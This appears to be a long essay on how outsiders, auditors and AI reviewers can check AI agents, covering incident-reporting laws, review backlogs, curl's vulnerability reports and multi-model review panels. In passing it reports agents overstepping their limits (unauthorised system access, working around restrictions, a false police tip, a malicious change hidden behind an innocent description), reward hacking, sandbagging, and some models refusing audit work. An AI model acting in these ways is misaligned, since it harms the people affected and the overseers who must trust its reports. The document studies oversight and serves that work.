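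The tip was one of several cases that Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact. It did not name the organisations involved, partly because they had asked it not to and partly to avoid exposing their weaknesses. These are fair reasons, but without the names outsiders cannot check the company's judgment. Police in Philadelphia gave their own account, which confirms that the tip did little damage and shows that the victim of an agent's mistake can go a long time without hearing of it.

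### What the law gives outsiders

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose models. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat. Members of the public can also report these incidents. The governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receives the reports, and its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal where anyone can file one confidentially.

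Few outsiders will have much to report under the law, which reserves the term "critical safety incident" for grave events, such as a loss of control over a model that kills or injures somebody. The Philadelphia tip would almost certainly not have qualified. According to Counsel Stack's copy of the statute, a report must give the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it was associated with the developer's internal use of a model. Outsiders often will not know whether an agent was working for a customer or for the company itself.

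The reports also remain largely out of public view. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that the state may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and suitable agencies, but that they are exempt from the public records law. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* says that Cal OES must publish an anonymised report on incidents every year from 2027. A volunteer will be able to learn from it what kinds of things go wrong, but perhaps not whether anyone else has reported the agent she is worried about.

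SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers who report certain risks or breaches of the law. This protection is valuable because employees can see the logs. But an independent researcher who publishes the same fault is not an employee, so they depend on whatever safe harbour the company offers.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. Developers will have to report critical safety incidents to the state's Department of Financial Services, where a new office will administer the law, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. They will have 72 hours to report. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* describes this deadline as one of the most contentious points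 in the negotiations.

New York's 72-hour deadline starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, and California's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers one. Even if these laws had covered the false tip, they could have shortened only the nine days Anthropic took to tell the police after noticing it, not the 72 days before anyone at the company noticed. A reporting deadline does not make a company search its logs, although an audit might.

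### Appointed auditors and the open community

An Illinois law signed in July will require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Companies may hire auditors sooner under the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The agreement is not legally binding, though ABC News reports that Trump has called it "morally binding."

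An auditor is an outsider, but not a member of an open community. Whoever appoints her decides what she may examine and can decline to appoint her again. If the company hires her, she has a financial reason not to displease it. Volunteers have no such reason, but the company does not have to show them anything.

Some tests require access that the public doesn't have. AISI asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had a live internet connection and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases, which a member of the public could not have switched off. AISI published its findings on 4 August, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that in nine of the 43 runs the model took actions outside the test's intended scope that affected real people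 and organisations. The test exposed other people to harm, and AISI no longer leaves internet access on by default.

Even preparing records for an outsider can uncover a fault. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. In August, it was gathering records for METR, an independent evaluator that also investigated OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face break-in, when it found a set that its first search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this set contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then scanned roughly 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found nothing else as serious. Neither METR nor any group of volunteers could have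 read nearly that many records, but the agents under review were also Claude models, so the reviewer might share their blind spots.

Users will see agents in more situations than a few auditors will. But auditors could make users' reports more useful by accepting complaints from the public and searching the company's logs for the agent responsible. A police department that doubted an odd tip could then ask the auditors about it, instead of having to rely on the company whose agent might have sent it.

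## When there is more to check than people can read

Users, volunteers and auditors can only check what they have time to read. If agents work faster than people can review, a community may have access to every record and still miss most faults, because nobody opens the records that contain them.

### The arithmetic of a review queue

Suppose agents produce *a* items per day, such as code changes or logs of finished tasks, and reviewers can handle *c* per day. If *a* is larger than *c*, the backlog grows by *a* − *c* items every day.

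If agents produce 1,000 items a day and reviewers can properly read only 20, the backlog grows by 980 a day. After 20 working days it holds 19,600 items. Even if the agents then stopped, the reviewers would need 980 working days, or nearly four years, to clear it. Reviewers therefore have to sample the items, skim them or delegate the reading.

Reading 20 items in 1,000 at random is a 2% sample. If a fault appears in a single item, the reviewers have a 2% chance of opening that item. If the same fault appears in 100 items spread over many days, the chance that they open at least one of them is

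1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87

or 87%. Both figures assume that a reviewer recognises the fault whenever she sees it. If she notices it only 20% of the time, they fall to 0.4% and 33%. Random sampling is therefore a good way to discover an agent's habits and a poor way to catch a single disaster, such as one deleted database. Even when it works, the sample contains only about two of the 100 cases, and somebody has to search for the rest.

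Reviewers can improve their odds by reading more of the risky items, such as payments and deletions. But they have to know beforehand which items are risky, and a form submitted to a public website, like the false tip in Philadelphia, might not have ranked as high-risk.

When reviewers skim, they are less likely to catch a problem in any item. Skimming is also hard for others to notice, because an approval looks the same whether the reviewer spent an hour or ten seconds on it.

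### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a goal of doubling their output with AI within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records to follow 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

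The company reached the goal in the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month to 44, and the company's total volume grew to 3.1 times its earlier level. The number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

| Share of pull requests | Before | At the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
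| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Review by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

Because the total also tripled, these shares imply that roughly nine times as many changes went through with no human review. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. People handled the extra work mainly by approving more pull requests without comment, and AI tools reviewed much of what people no longer reviewed.

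The code did not visibly get worse. Reverts made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. He and his colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they cannot rule out a slower decline. Somebody has to notice a fault before reverting it, and people were looking less closely. The study also ended ten months after the announcement, and many vulnerabilities go unnoticed for years.

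This company was unusually keen on AI and put no limit on what developers could spend on it, so other companies may see smaller changes. The pressure on reviewers seems widespread, though. In a survey reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 respondents said more pull requests had needed review since AI-written ones became common in their projects.

### How overseers save effort, and whether they lose skill

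For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers, most of whom used software agents every day. The developers did much of their oversight before there was anything to review, by configuring what an agent could do and working out a plan with it. Later they watched it run and reviewed the result.

They also took shortcuts. Some treated passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, although tests cover only the cases somebody thought to include. The interviews are good evidence that skilled people take such shortcuts, but they do not measure how often, or how many faults get through as a result. Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked at the same company as the researchers.

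*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) makes the more worrying claim that long use of AI weakens the skills oversight needs. Someone who supervises an agent gets less practice at the work, so she becomes worse at noticing when something is wrong and at taking over. People who rely on agents from the start may never acquire these skills. As a machine does more of the work, its operator becomes less prepared for it to fail, which Bainbridge described in 1983 as an irony of automation. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers train models on human feedback, so poor oversight could in turn affect the agents.

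Nobody has yet tested this argument as a whole. It draws on studies of older forms of automation, early research into people who write with AI, and the interviews with the 17 developers. Passi is also an author of the interview study and of *The Oversight Fallacy*, so the agreement between these works is weaker support than it might seem. A direct test would plant faults in agents' work and compare how many are found by long-term agent users and by similar developers who still write most of their own code.

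Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating overseers, training them to recognise fatigue, and making sure they keep practising the underlying work. These measures seem sensible, but they take time away from reviewing, which lengthens the queue in the short run.

### curl: from invented flaws to too many real ones

The free program curl transfers data over the internet and runs inside phones, cars, televisions and game consoles. In September 2025 its security team had seven maintainers, who received three or four vulnerability reports a week. Assessing one took anywhere from hours to several days, according to *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) by Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project.

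By then, people were using language models to write reports, many of which were nonsense. Stenberg's talk slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), analyze one that described a function that did not exist and a crash that never happened. Until 1 February 2026, the project paid rewards for real vulnerabilities, which gave people a reason to send in guesses.

The reports soon got much better. In April, *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) said nonsense reports were no longer a problem. About 15% to 16% of reports identified a real vulnerability, at least as high a share as before AI-written reports arrived, and a growing share of the others identified ordinary bugs. Better models probably account for much of the improvement. Ending the rewards may have helped, but it can't be the whole explanation, because developers from 27 other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel,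 told Stenberg that they were seeing the same trend.

But the maintainers were now busier than ever. On one day in May they received 18 reports, as many as they had received in two months two years earlier, according to Stenberg's newsletter of 18 May 2026. During one stretch in October they received about ten a day. If each report took two people half a day, the team of seven would get ten person-days of work every day. Accurate reports also take longer to handle than invented ones, because the maintainers have to understand the problem, decide how serious it is and repair it.

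Some people advised the project to ignore anything written with AI. Stenberg (2026) replied in *ignore the slop* that a real vulnerability endangers users no matter who found it, and that AI had played some part in every one of the hundreds of recent reports. Instead, the project limited each contributor to two open pull requests, whether or not they used AI (Stenberg's newsletter, 24 October). To avoid being overwhelmed, it has also required people since 26 October to report vulnerabilities of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can comment on the assessment or propose a fix, while more serious ones stay private (Stenberg, 2026, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*).

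The new policy is meant to relieve overload through more community oversight. Stenberg admits that each report will still need as much work and that attackers will have a little longer to exploit minor flaws, but he hopes more people will share the work.

On 5 November, a scanning service run by Anthropic, which curl had asked to join, sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg (2026) reports that the maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one was completely wrong, since the proposed fix would have created the vulnerability described in the report. So 91% of the reports identified something to fix, but only 11% identified a vulnerability. Although the reports were public, Stenberg credits the maintainers with working through them. Eleven of the bugs were still waiting for a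 fix on 18 November, and he was considering leaving the service if it kept sending such trivial findings.

Curl's experience suggests that a community checking agents will need to do more than weed out false alarms. Stenberg says that AI-written reports often demonstrate the problem well, but are much too long and still exaggerate its severity, as human reporters also do. A reporter who ranks findings honestly, explains them briefly and includes a working fix saves maintainers far more time than one who only finds faults.

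### Delegating the reading to AI

Many developers already use AI to help them review code. In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used it to understand a change or guide their review, and 25% used it to decide which parts of a change to read first. Between 13% and 23% let it write review comments on its own.

The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had to delegate much more. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another. Many transcripts were millions of tokens (words or pieces of words) long. If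 the transcripts averaged only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 working years to read every transcript once.

The team therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, many of which directed agents of their own. This used about $400,000 worth of API credits (a prepaid allowance for running a model), which OpenAI provided for free but few volunteer groups could afford. That is around $300 per transcript, although the credits also paid for analysing the messages.

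The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, more than the team could check thoroughly, and some of it was wrong. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, which the team did not notice for some time, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change with an innocent description, and the summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the team asked another analysis agent to look again, it suggested that the first summary might have been too harsh. The two analysis agents ran on the same model, so their errors were likely to be correlated.

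GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found no case in which the model lied to the investigators, but could not rule out that it had misled them and was not confident of being able to tell if it had.

The team could check some things by sampling. To find out whether OpenAI had given them the relevant transcripts, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the message board. A sample of 100 is enough to answer a question about a large share of the messages, but it could not have ruled out a single important lie somewhere in the analysis.

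METR thinks a careful human with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but no human team could have read the material in six days.

### How reliably AI audits AI

*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) tested AI auditors on transcripts METR had collected from agents doing test tasks. Human reviewers had already labelled which transcripts contained misconduct. Hall and Thompson gave five models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, almost the same instructions METR had used in its own tests, then compared the models' verdicts with the human labels.

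The auditors looked for two kinds of misconduct. Reward hacking means cheating to get a high score, as when OpenAI's model o3 altered the program that graded it so that every answer would pass. Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability. When the auditors wrongly flagged 5% of the innocent transcripts, the best of them caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. Most of the sandbagging was artificial, because researchers had told a model to sabotage its task and then edited those instructions out of its reasoning. An agent that sandbagged without being told to might leave different clues.

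Suppose 5 transcripts in 1,000 contain sandbagging. An auditor with these error rates would flag four of them, along with about 50 innocent ones. A person would then have to read 54 transcripts, of which only 7% contained sandbagging. That is still a good use of her time, since 54 transcripts chosen at random would contain 0.27 cases on average, about a fifteenth as many. But with a million transcripts a day, she would have about 50,000 false alarms to read each day, and the auditor would still miss one in five cases.

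Hall and Thompson conclude that these auditors are not good enough where it is vital to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misconduct is. If *p* is the true share of transcripts with sandbagging, the share that the auditor flags will be

0.80*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*)

If the auditor flags 12.5% of transcripts, *p* must be 10%. The estimate is less reliable when misconduct is rare. At a true rate of 0.5%, the auditor would flag 5.4% of transcripts, compared with 5% if there were no sandbagging. A small rise in its false alarm rate, perhaps because the new transcripts covered unfamiliar tasks, would produce the same increase. People therefore still need to read the flagged transcripts when misconduct is rare.

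Working out what happened across a whole set of records is harder than judging one transcript. *how good are slop vestigators* (2026) tested 12 models on the logs from the German wiki where OpenAI's agents had pooled answers. Each model had up to two hours to write a report, which another model compared with 38 findings from a human investigation. The best model, Claude Opus 5, averaged 51.5% on a score that combined coverage of the findings with the quality of the summary. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model METR had relied on, scored 29% with ten minutes and 48.6% with two hours. A report could lose points without containing anything false, because it had to be short and earned no credit for true discoveries that the human investigators had missed. But someone who read only the AI report would have missed much of what people had found.

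Some of the most capable models refused to do the work. Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 refused to assess Hall and Thompson's transcripts, and Fable 5.1 refused to investigate the wiki. Opus 5 did investigate it, but in several runs the older Opus 4.8 took over partway through. Different instructions might have avoided these refusals, but a community that plans to rely on a particular model should check that it will do the task.

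The choice of model also affected what the investigation found. OpenAI's models were much less likely than others to conclude that the agents on the wiki came from an AI company. They did about as badly when the researchers altered the logs to point to Anthropic, so bias in OpenAI's favor doesn't fully explain the result. Investigators who used only OpenAI's models would have been more likely to miss where the agents came from.

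## AI systems reviewing one another's work

A community that uses AI to review work has to decide how many reviewers should examine each item and whether they should see one another's verdicts. The reviewers can work separately and have someone combine their findings, discuss the work until they agree, argue opposite sides before a judge, or pass doubtful cases to a stronger model or a person. Software companies already use the simplest arrangement, a single reviewer, on a large scale.

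### One agent writes and another reviews

By November 2025, an AI model was reviewing every pull request in OpenAI's internal repositories, according to the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025). The model sends developers comments on their proposed changes. It can also read the rest of the project's code, which improved its reviews a lot because a change that looks correct by itself may break something elsewhere. More than 80% of developers' reactions to the comments were positive.

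OpenAI had to choose how much its code reviewer should report. GPT-5 found more of the real faults when told to list every possible issue than when told to report only serious bugs it was sure of, but it also raised many more false alarms. Trębacz suggests that a comment is worth making if the harm it is likely to prevent outweighs the effort of checking it plus the harm it would do if wrong. OpenAI trained its reviewer to be right more often than the original GPT-5, since developers ignore a tool that raises too many false alarms.

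The 80% figure covers only the comments the reviewer made, so it doesn't measure how many faults the reviewer missed. Developers can also misjudge a comment. Trębacz more than once dismissed a comment on her own code as wrong, then found after an hour's work that the model was right. She also reports that, even though the review offers no guarantees, people were starting to rely on it as verification.

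The agents that write and review the code are both part of the same model, Codex, so they may share blind spots. The model might even learn to write code with flaws that its own reviews miss, and OpenAI tests for this.

### Separate reviews, combined afterwards

When several AI reviewers work separately, each receives the same work and lists its faults or scores it without seeing the others' reviews. A program or another model then merges the lists or averages the scores. Faults can go unreported because every reviewer misses them, or because only one reviewer mentions them and they are dropped when the lists are merged.

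In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) tested a team of AI reviewers by planting 357 errors in 30 recent scientific papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors ranged from a wrong second decimal to a conclusion that reversed what a cited paper had found. The reviewers received four versions of each paper, one clean and three with planted errors. The clean versions showed how often a reviewer flagged something that was not wrong.

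Their own team of agents, Skepthical, has specialists for citations, mathematics and numbers. For general problems, models from two companies write separate reports and a model from a third company merges them. The table compares the team with single models and with Claude Code, a coding agent that can run programs and download papers. "False flags" is the share of a reviewer's complaints about the clean versions that the judges found clearly wrong.

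| Reviewer | Astrophysics: errors found | Astrophysics: false flags | Machine learning: errors found | Machine learning: false flags |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5, one-sentence prompt | 60.5% | 8.7% | 63.9% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5, 471-word prompt | 68.9% | 17.1% | 76.1% | 21.4% |
| GPT-5.5, 5,946-word prompt | 61.3% | 3.4% | 81.1% | 13.0% |
| Claude Code, 5,946-word prompt | 61.0% | 3.5% | 73.3% | 6.8% |
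| Skepthical (team) | 70.6% | 2.8% | 76.7% | 4.0% |

The team found no more errors than one GPT-5.5 with a good short prompt, within the margin of error, but it raised far fewer false flags. It cost $2.41 per paper, more than four times the $0.55 average for a single model with the long prompt. Zubeldia and colleagues did not test what four such single reviews would find together. Skepthical's advantage may also come partly from using several companies' models.

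Choosing a good model mattered more than forming a team. With the one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 found five times as many astrophysics errors as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which found 11.9% of them. Two small open models trained specifically for reviewing found less than 3% of the errors in either field, so a community that added ten such models to its panel would gain almost nothing.

The team's biggest lead was on astrophysics citations, where it found 46.7% of the errors and no other system found more than 28.9%. Skepthical has to fetch and read the cited papers. Claude Code could have fetched them too but never did, according to the logs. The team had no such lead in machine learning, apparently because the models already knew the literature well enough to spot many false citations from memory. A required check therefore helps most when reviewers can't rely on what they already know.

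The benchmark leaves out questions such as whether an experiment was worth doing or lacked an important control. Other tests gave less encouraging results. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) asked four models to review 200 articles already published in journals such as Nature and Cell. The models recommended major revision or rejection in 75.6% of their reviews. The rate for individual models ranged from 17.5% to 100%, and a model that objects to every article doesn't help an editor choose between them. When Hamroun planted one flaw in each article, the models found between 17.0% and 60.5% of the flaws.

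*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) reports that AI reviewers missed verified errors, gave inflated scores and described figures they had not been given. AI reviewers can be too harsh or too lenient, depending on the model and the instructions, so a community should test its reviewers on work whose faults it already knows.

#### Whether models favour their own family

Zubeldia and colleagues used three models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, to judge whether each review had identified the planted error. To test whether judges favoured reviews by models from their own company, they compared the verdict of the judge from the reviewer's company with those of the other two judges on the same error. They found no sign of favouritism. Judges from the reviewer's company credited reviews slightly less often than the other judges did, by an average of 1.4 percentage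 points in astrophysics and 0.2 in machine learning.

Goel and colleagues, by contrast, found that AI judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, but those judges had no answer key. Zubeldia's judges had a description of the planted error and only had to look for it in the review, which left little room for preference. Correlations between judges were at least 0.90 when the panel looked for planted errors, but 0.32 to 0.58 when the same kind of panel had to decide whether a complaint about a clean paper was justified. The favouritism test did not cover those harder judgments, and it could not detect a preference that all three judges shared, such as one for the way AI reviews are written.

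### One AI review against one human review

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared AI reviews of 124 papers with 134 reviews of the same papers by well-paid human experts. Most of the papers' authors had rated the human reviews highly. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the AI reviews, and GPT-5.5 judged which review was better. The AI reviews won on every criterion and made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate. Former journal editors who judged a sample also preferred the AI reviews.

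Heng Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, questions both AI and human judges of reviews. An AI judge may favor reviews written by another AI, and an editor who has not studied the paper closely may not be able to tell whether a review identifies the paper's central problem. King and Worthington anticipated the first objection by rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style and checking claims against the papers. The second is harder to answer without asking the papers' authors, or people who have studied the papers as closely as the reviewers did.

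*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports what authors thought of AI reviews at the AAAI-26 conference, which added one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of its 22,977 papers. Authors rated the AI reviews higher than the human ones in most categories, but named weak judgment of the big picture, nitpicking and wordiness as their main faults. Li points out that authors did not have to answer the AI reviews point by point, as they would an ordinary reviewer's. They might have liked the AI reviews less if they had.

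A better single review does not make a better panel, though, if every reviewer makes the same points.

### Eight models and 1,404 conference papers

In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, published on 3 December 2026, Yuxiang Wei and colleagues tested panels of up to eight models from different families, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Kimi. The models reviewed 1,404 papers submitted to six machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2025. The researchers compared the models with the human record at four stages: the separate reviews, the authors' reply, the discussion among reviewers, and the area chair's decision.

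Each model's scores agreed with a human reviewer's about as well as another human's did, and Kimi K3 came closest. But the eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers would. Their scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as people's, so much of what each additional model contributed was redundant. Kohli measured a similar figure, 2.18 effective votes, for nine models on a much simpler task.

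Together, the eight models missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. A second group of people would also miss many of them, so this may be less serious than it sounds. In Liu and colleagues' NeurIPS data, only about five of a typical paper's issues were raised by more than one reviewer. A second human committee could therefore have repeated at most five of the roughly 16 issues that a first committee of four raised, or less than a third, while Wei and colleagues' models covered more than half. The comparison is rough because the two studies divided reviews into separate points differently. Still, the high correlation between the models is a better reason for concern than the share of weaknesses they missed.

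The later stages did not correct the shared errors. Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026) explains that when the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings. The growing agreement would have made the panel look more certain to anyone watching the discussion.

Nine models then acted as area chair. All nine disagreed with the conference's real decision on 11.2% of papers when given AI reviews, compared with 5.8% when given the original human reviews. With the AI reviews, all nine accepted one paper that the conference had rejected, but most of them rejected it with the human reviews. All nine acceptances depended on the same AI reviews, so they were not independent pieces of evidence.

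Some of the gap between 11.2% and 5.8% was to be expected, because the real area chairs had based their decisions on those same human reviews, and anyone who reads them is more likely to reach the same decision. The conference may also have made wrong decisions. The study measures agreement with people, and its main count of missed weaknesses leaves out real problems that only the models noticed. But the models' convergence in discussion would be a problem in any field, because it removes disagreement that might have prompted a person to look more closely.

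### Discussion until agreement

In a discussion, each reviewer first gives an answer with reasons. Each then reads the others' answers and may change its own, and they repeat this for a fixed number of rounds or until all agree. The result is one answer, often with a joint explanation. Discussion works well when a reviewer has a reason that the others can check. If one reviewer has written a test that makes a program crash, for example, the others can run it and change their answers based on the result.

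Having AI systems review one another's work is less effective when reviewers change their minds because they are outnumbered. Suppose five reviewers each have a 70% chance of being right, independently of one another. A majority vote of their first answers is right 84% of the time. If they discuss the question first and all adopt the first speaker's opinion, their decisions are unanimous but right only 70% of the time.

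#### What happens when people see one another's answers

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) demonstrated a milder form of this in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*. They asked 144 students factual questions, such as the length of Switzerland's border with Italy, and paid them for accurate estimates. The students answered each question five times. Between rounds, some saw no one else's answers, some saw the group's average and some saw every individual estimate.

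Students who saw others' answers moved their estimates closer together. The group's average did not become more accurate, but the range of estimates shrank, sometimes so far that the true value lay near its edge or outside it. The students also became more confident. The narrower range is the worst part of the result for anyone trying to judge how uncertain a group is, because the spread of opinions had been a useful warning.

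But the students saw only numbers, and people who can explain their answers may do better. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2018), members of a large audience answered questions alone and then discussed some of them in groups of five. The average of four groups' agreed answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual answers. The groups could not hear one another, so an error in one did not spread to the rest. A community could similarly hold several small discussions and compare their results, instead of holding one large discussion.

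#### Conformity between models

AI reviewers exchange reasons, but this does not always help. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) found that discussion could lower a group's accuracy even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones. Models often gave up a correct answer after reading a peer's faulty reasoning.

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) uses a mathematical model to explain why discussion alone may not make AI agents more accurate on average. In the model, each agent has a certain probability of giving the right answer and shifts its opinion towards whatever answers it hears. If the agents in a group are each 60% likely to give the right answer, then on average 60% of the messages they receive will support it, so the expected probability stays at 60%, although individual groups may move up or down. A process whose expected value stays the same in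 this way is called a martingale. The expected probability would rise if agents were more easily moved by correct arguments than by wrong ones, which is why checkable evidence is valuable.

A fair test of discussion among AI agents compares it with a method that uses a similar amount of computing. Ten agents that answer once and then revise three times produce 40 answers, and they must also read one another's answers before each revision. Comparing the group with one model that answers once makes gains from this extra computing look like gains from discussion. In Choi and colleagues' tests on seven benchmarks, a simple vote on the agents' first answers accounted for most of the improvement that others had attributed to discussion.

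*The Cost Of Consensus* (2026) compared group discussion with independent review. Teams of ten copies of a small open model discussed hard mathematics and general-knowledge questions for three rounds, while other copies reconsidered their own answers without seeing any others. The isolated copies did better. Some agents were also given reasoning from unrelated problems, to control for the effect of having more text to read. These models were much weaker than the leading ones, and copies of one model give each other little new information, so the result is stronger evidence against using teams of identical models than against using mixed teams.

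Mutual checking can also fail without conformity, when models make the same mistake independently. *Scaling Reasoning Depth Reveals Three Tiers of Failure in Multi-Model Mathematical Deduction* followed three models that solved 15 competition problems and checked one another's solutions. In two of the 11 errors, models independently reached the same wrong answer through the same invalid step. Eleven errors are too few to reliably estimate how often this happens, but a reviewer that believes the invalid step is correct will approve it however carefully it reads.

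*Debate Diversity Collapse* (2026), a blog post on tianpan.co, suggests that a panel's votes no longer carry information when its members disagree as little on hard questions as on easy ones. A community could watch for this warning sign without knowing any correct answers.

### Debate before a judge

In a debate, two models must defend different answers to the same question, which preserves the disagreement that discussion tends to remove. They take turns presenting evidence and attacking each other's arguments. A judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides which model is right without having seen all the material. The hope is that judging an argument takes less skill than producing one, because the opponent has an incentive to point out its weak parts.

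In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested whether debates between language models help judges answer questions correctly. The judges had to choose between two answers to a question about a story that only the debaters could read. Human judges chose correctly 88% of the time with a debate and 60% without one, while model judges scored 76% and 48%.

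Without a debate, the judges did little better than guessing, so the experiment shows that a debate can give a judge information she lacks. It does not show that a debate works better than letting her read the story. One debater also always defended the right answer. When a community checks an agent's work, there may be nobody who knows what the fault is, and two debaters with the same blind spot can argue at length about the wrong thing.

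The judge can also fail by rewarding good writing over good evidence. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* found that asking a model to rewrite a paper could significantly raise the scores AI reviewers gave it. Debaters might use the same trick. In Khan's debates, they could support their claims by quoting the story, and a program checked the quotations against the text. A debate about an agent's conduct would need something similar, such as quotations linked to the agent's log.

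### Tiers that pass doubtful cases upwards

Separate reviews, discussions and debates take the same effort for every case. A tiered system is meant to save effort by sending only some cases to its best reviewers. In *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) built one for health questions, modelled on how a nurse refers a patient to a doctor and the doctor to a specialist.

1. A recruiting agent reads the case and selects the medical roles it needs.
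2. A routing agent assigns each role to one of three tiers and sends the case to the first reviewers.
3. Each reviewer gives a level of risk, a confidence between 0 and 1, its reasons, and a yes or no on whether the case should go up. Reviewers in one tier may discuss the case.
4. If any reviewer says yes, or the tier agrees to it, the system offers the case to the next tier, which may accept it or send it back with comments.
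5. A final agent reads all the opinions and writes the decision. The system can also ask for a human clinician.

The researchers compared their system with other arrangements, using Gemini 2.5 Pro throughout. The table shows four of their five benchmarks, where higher scores are better. The second row gives the best score on each benchmark from five ways of prompting one model.

| Method | Red teaming | SafetyBench | Medical triage | MM-Safety |
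| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One model, plain question | 48.5 | 90.8 | 53.2 | 84.7 |
| One model, best of five prompts | 57.9 | 91.3 | 57.1 | 89.2 |
| Majority vote | 54.4 | 85.2 | 54.1 | 78.6 |
| Debate between models | 60.6 | 86.0 | 55.5 | 87.4 |
| Tiers | 64.6 | 92.0 | 62.0 | 90.3 |

The tiered system scored best on all five benchmarks. On the first four, its lead over a well-prompted single model was about 5 points on triage, about 7 on red teaming (deliberately hostile questions) and only about 1 on each of the other two. Debate beat the best single-model prompt on red teaming and the fifth benchmark, but not on the other three. Picking the best of five prompts after the tests slightly inflates the single model's scores. But Kim, Jeong and colleagues did not give every method the same computing budget, and the tiered system also had an advantage because it could make many more model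 calls per case.

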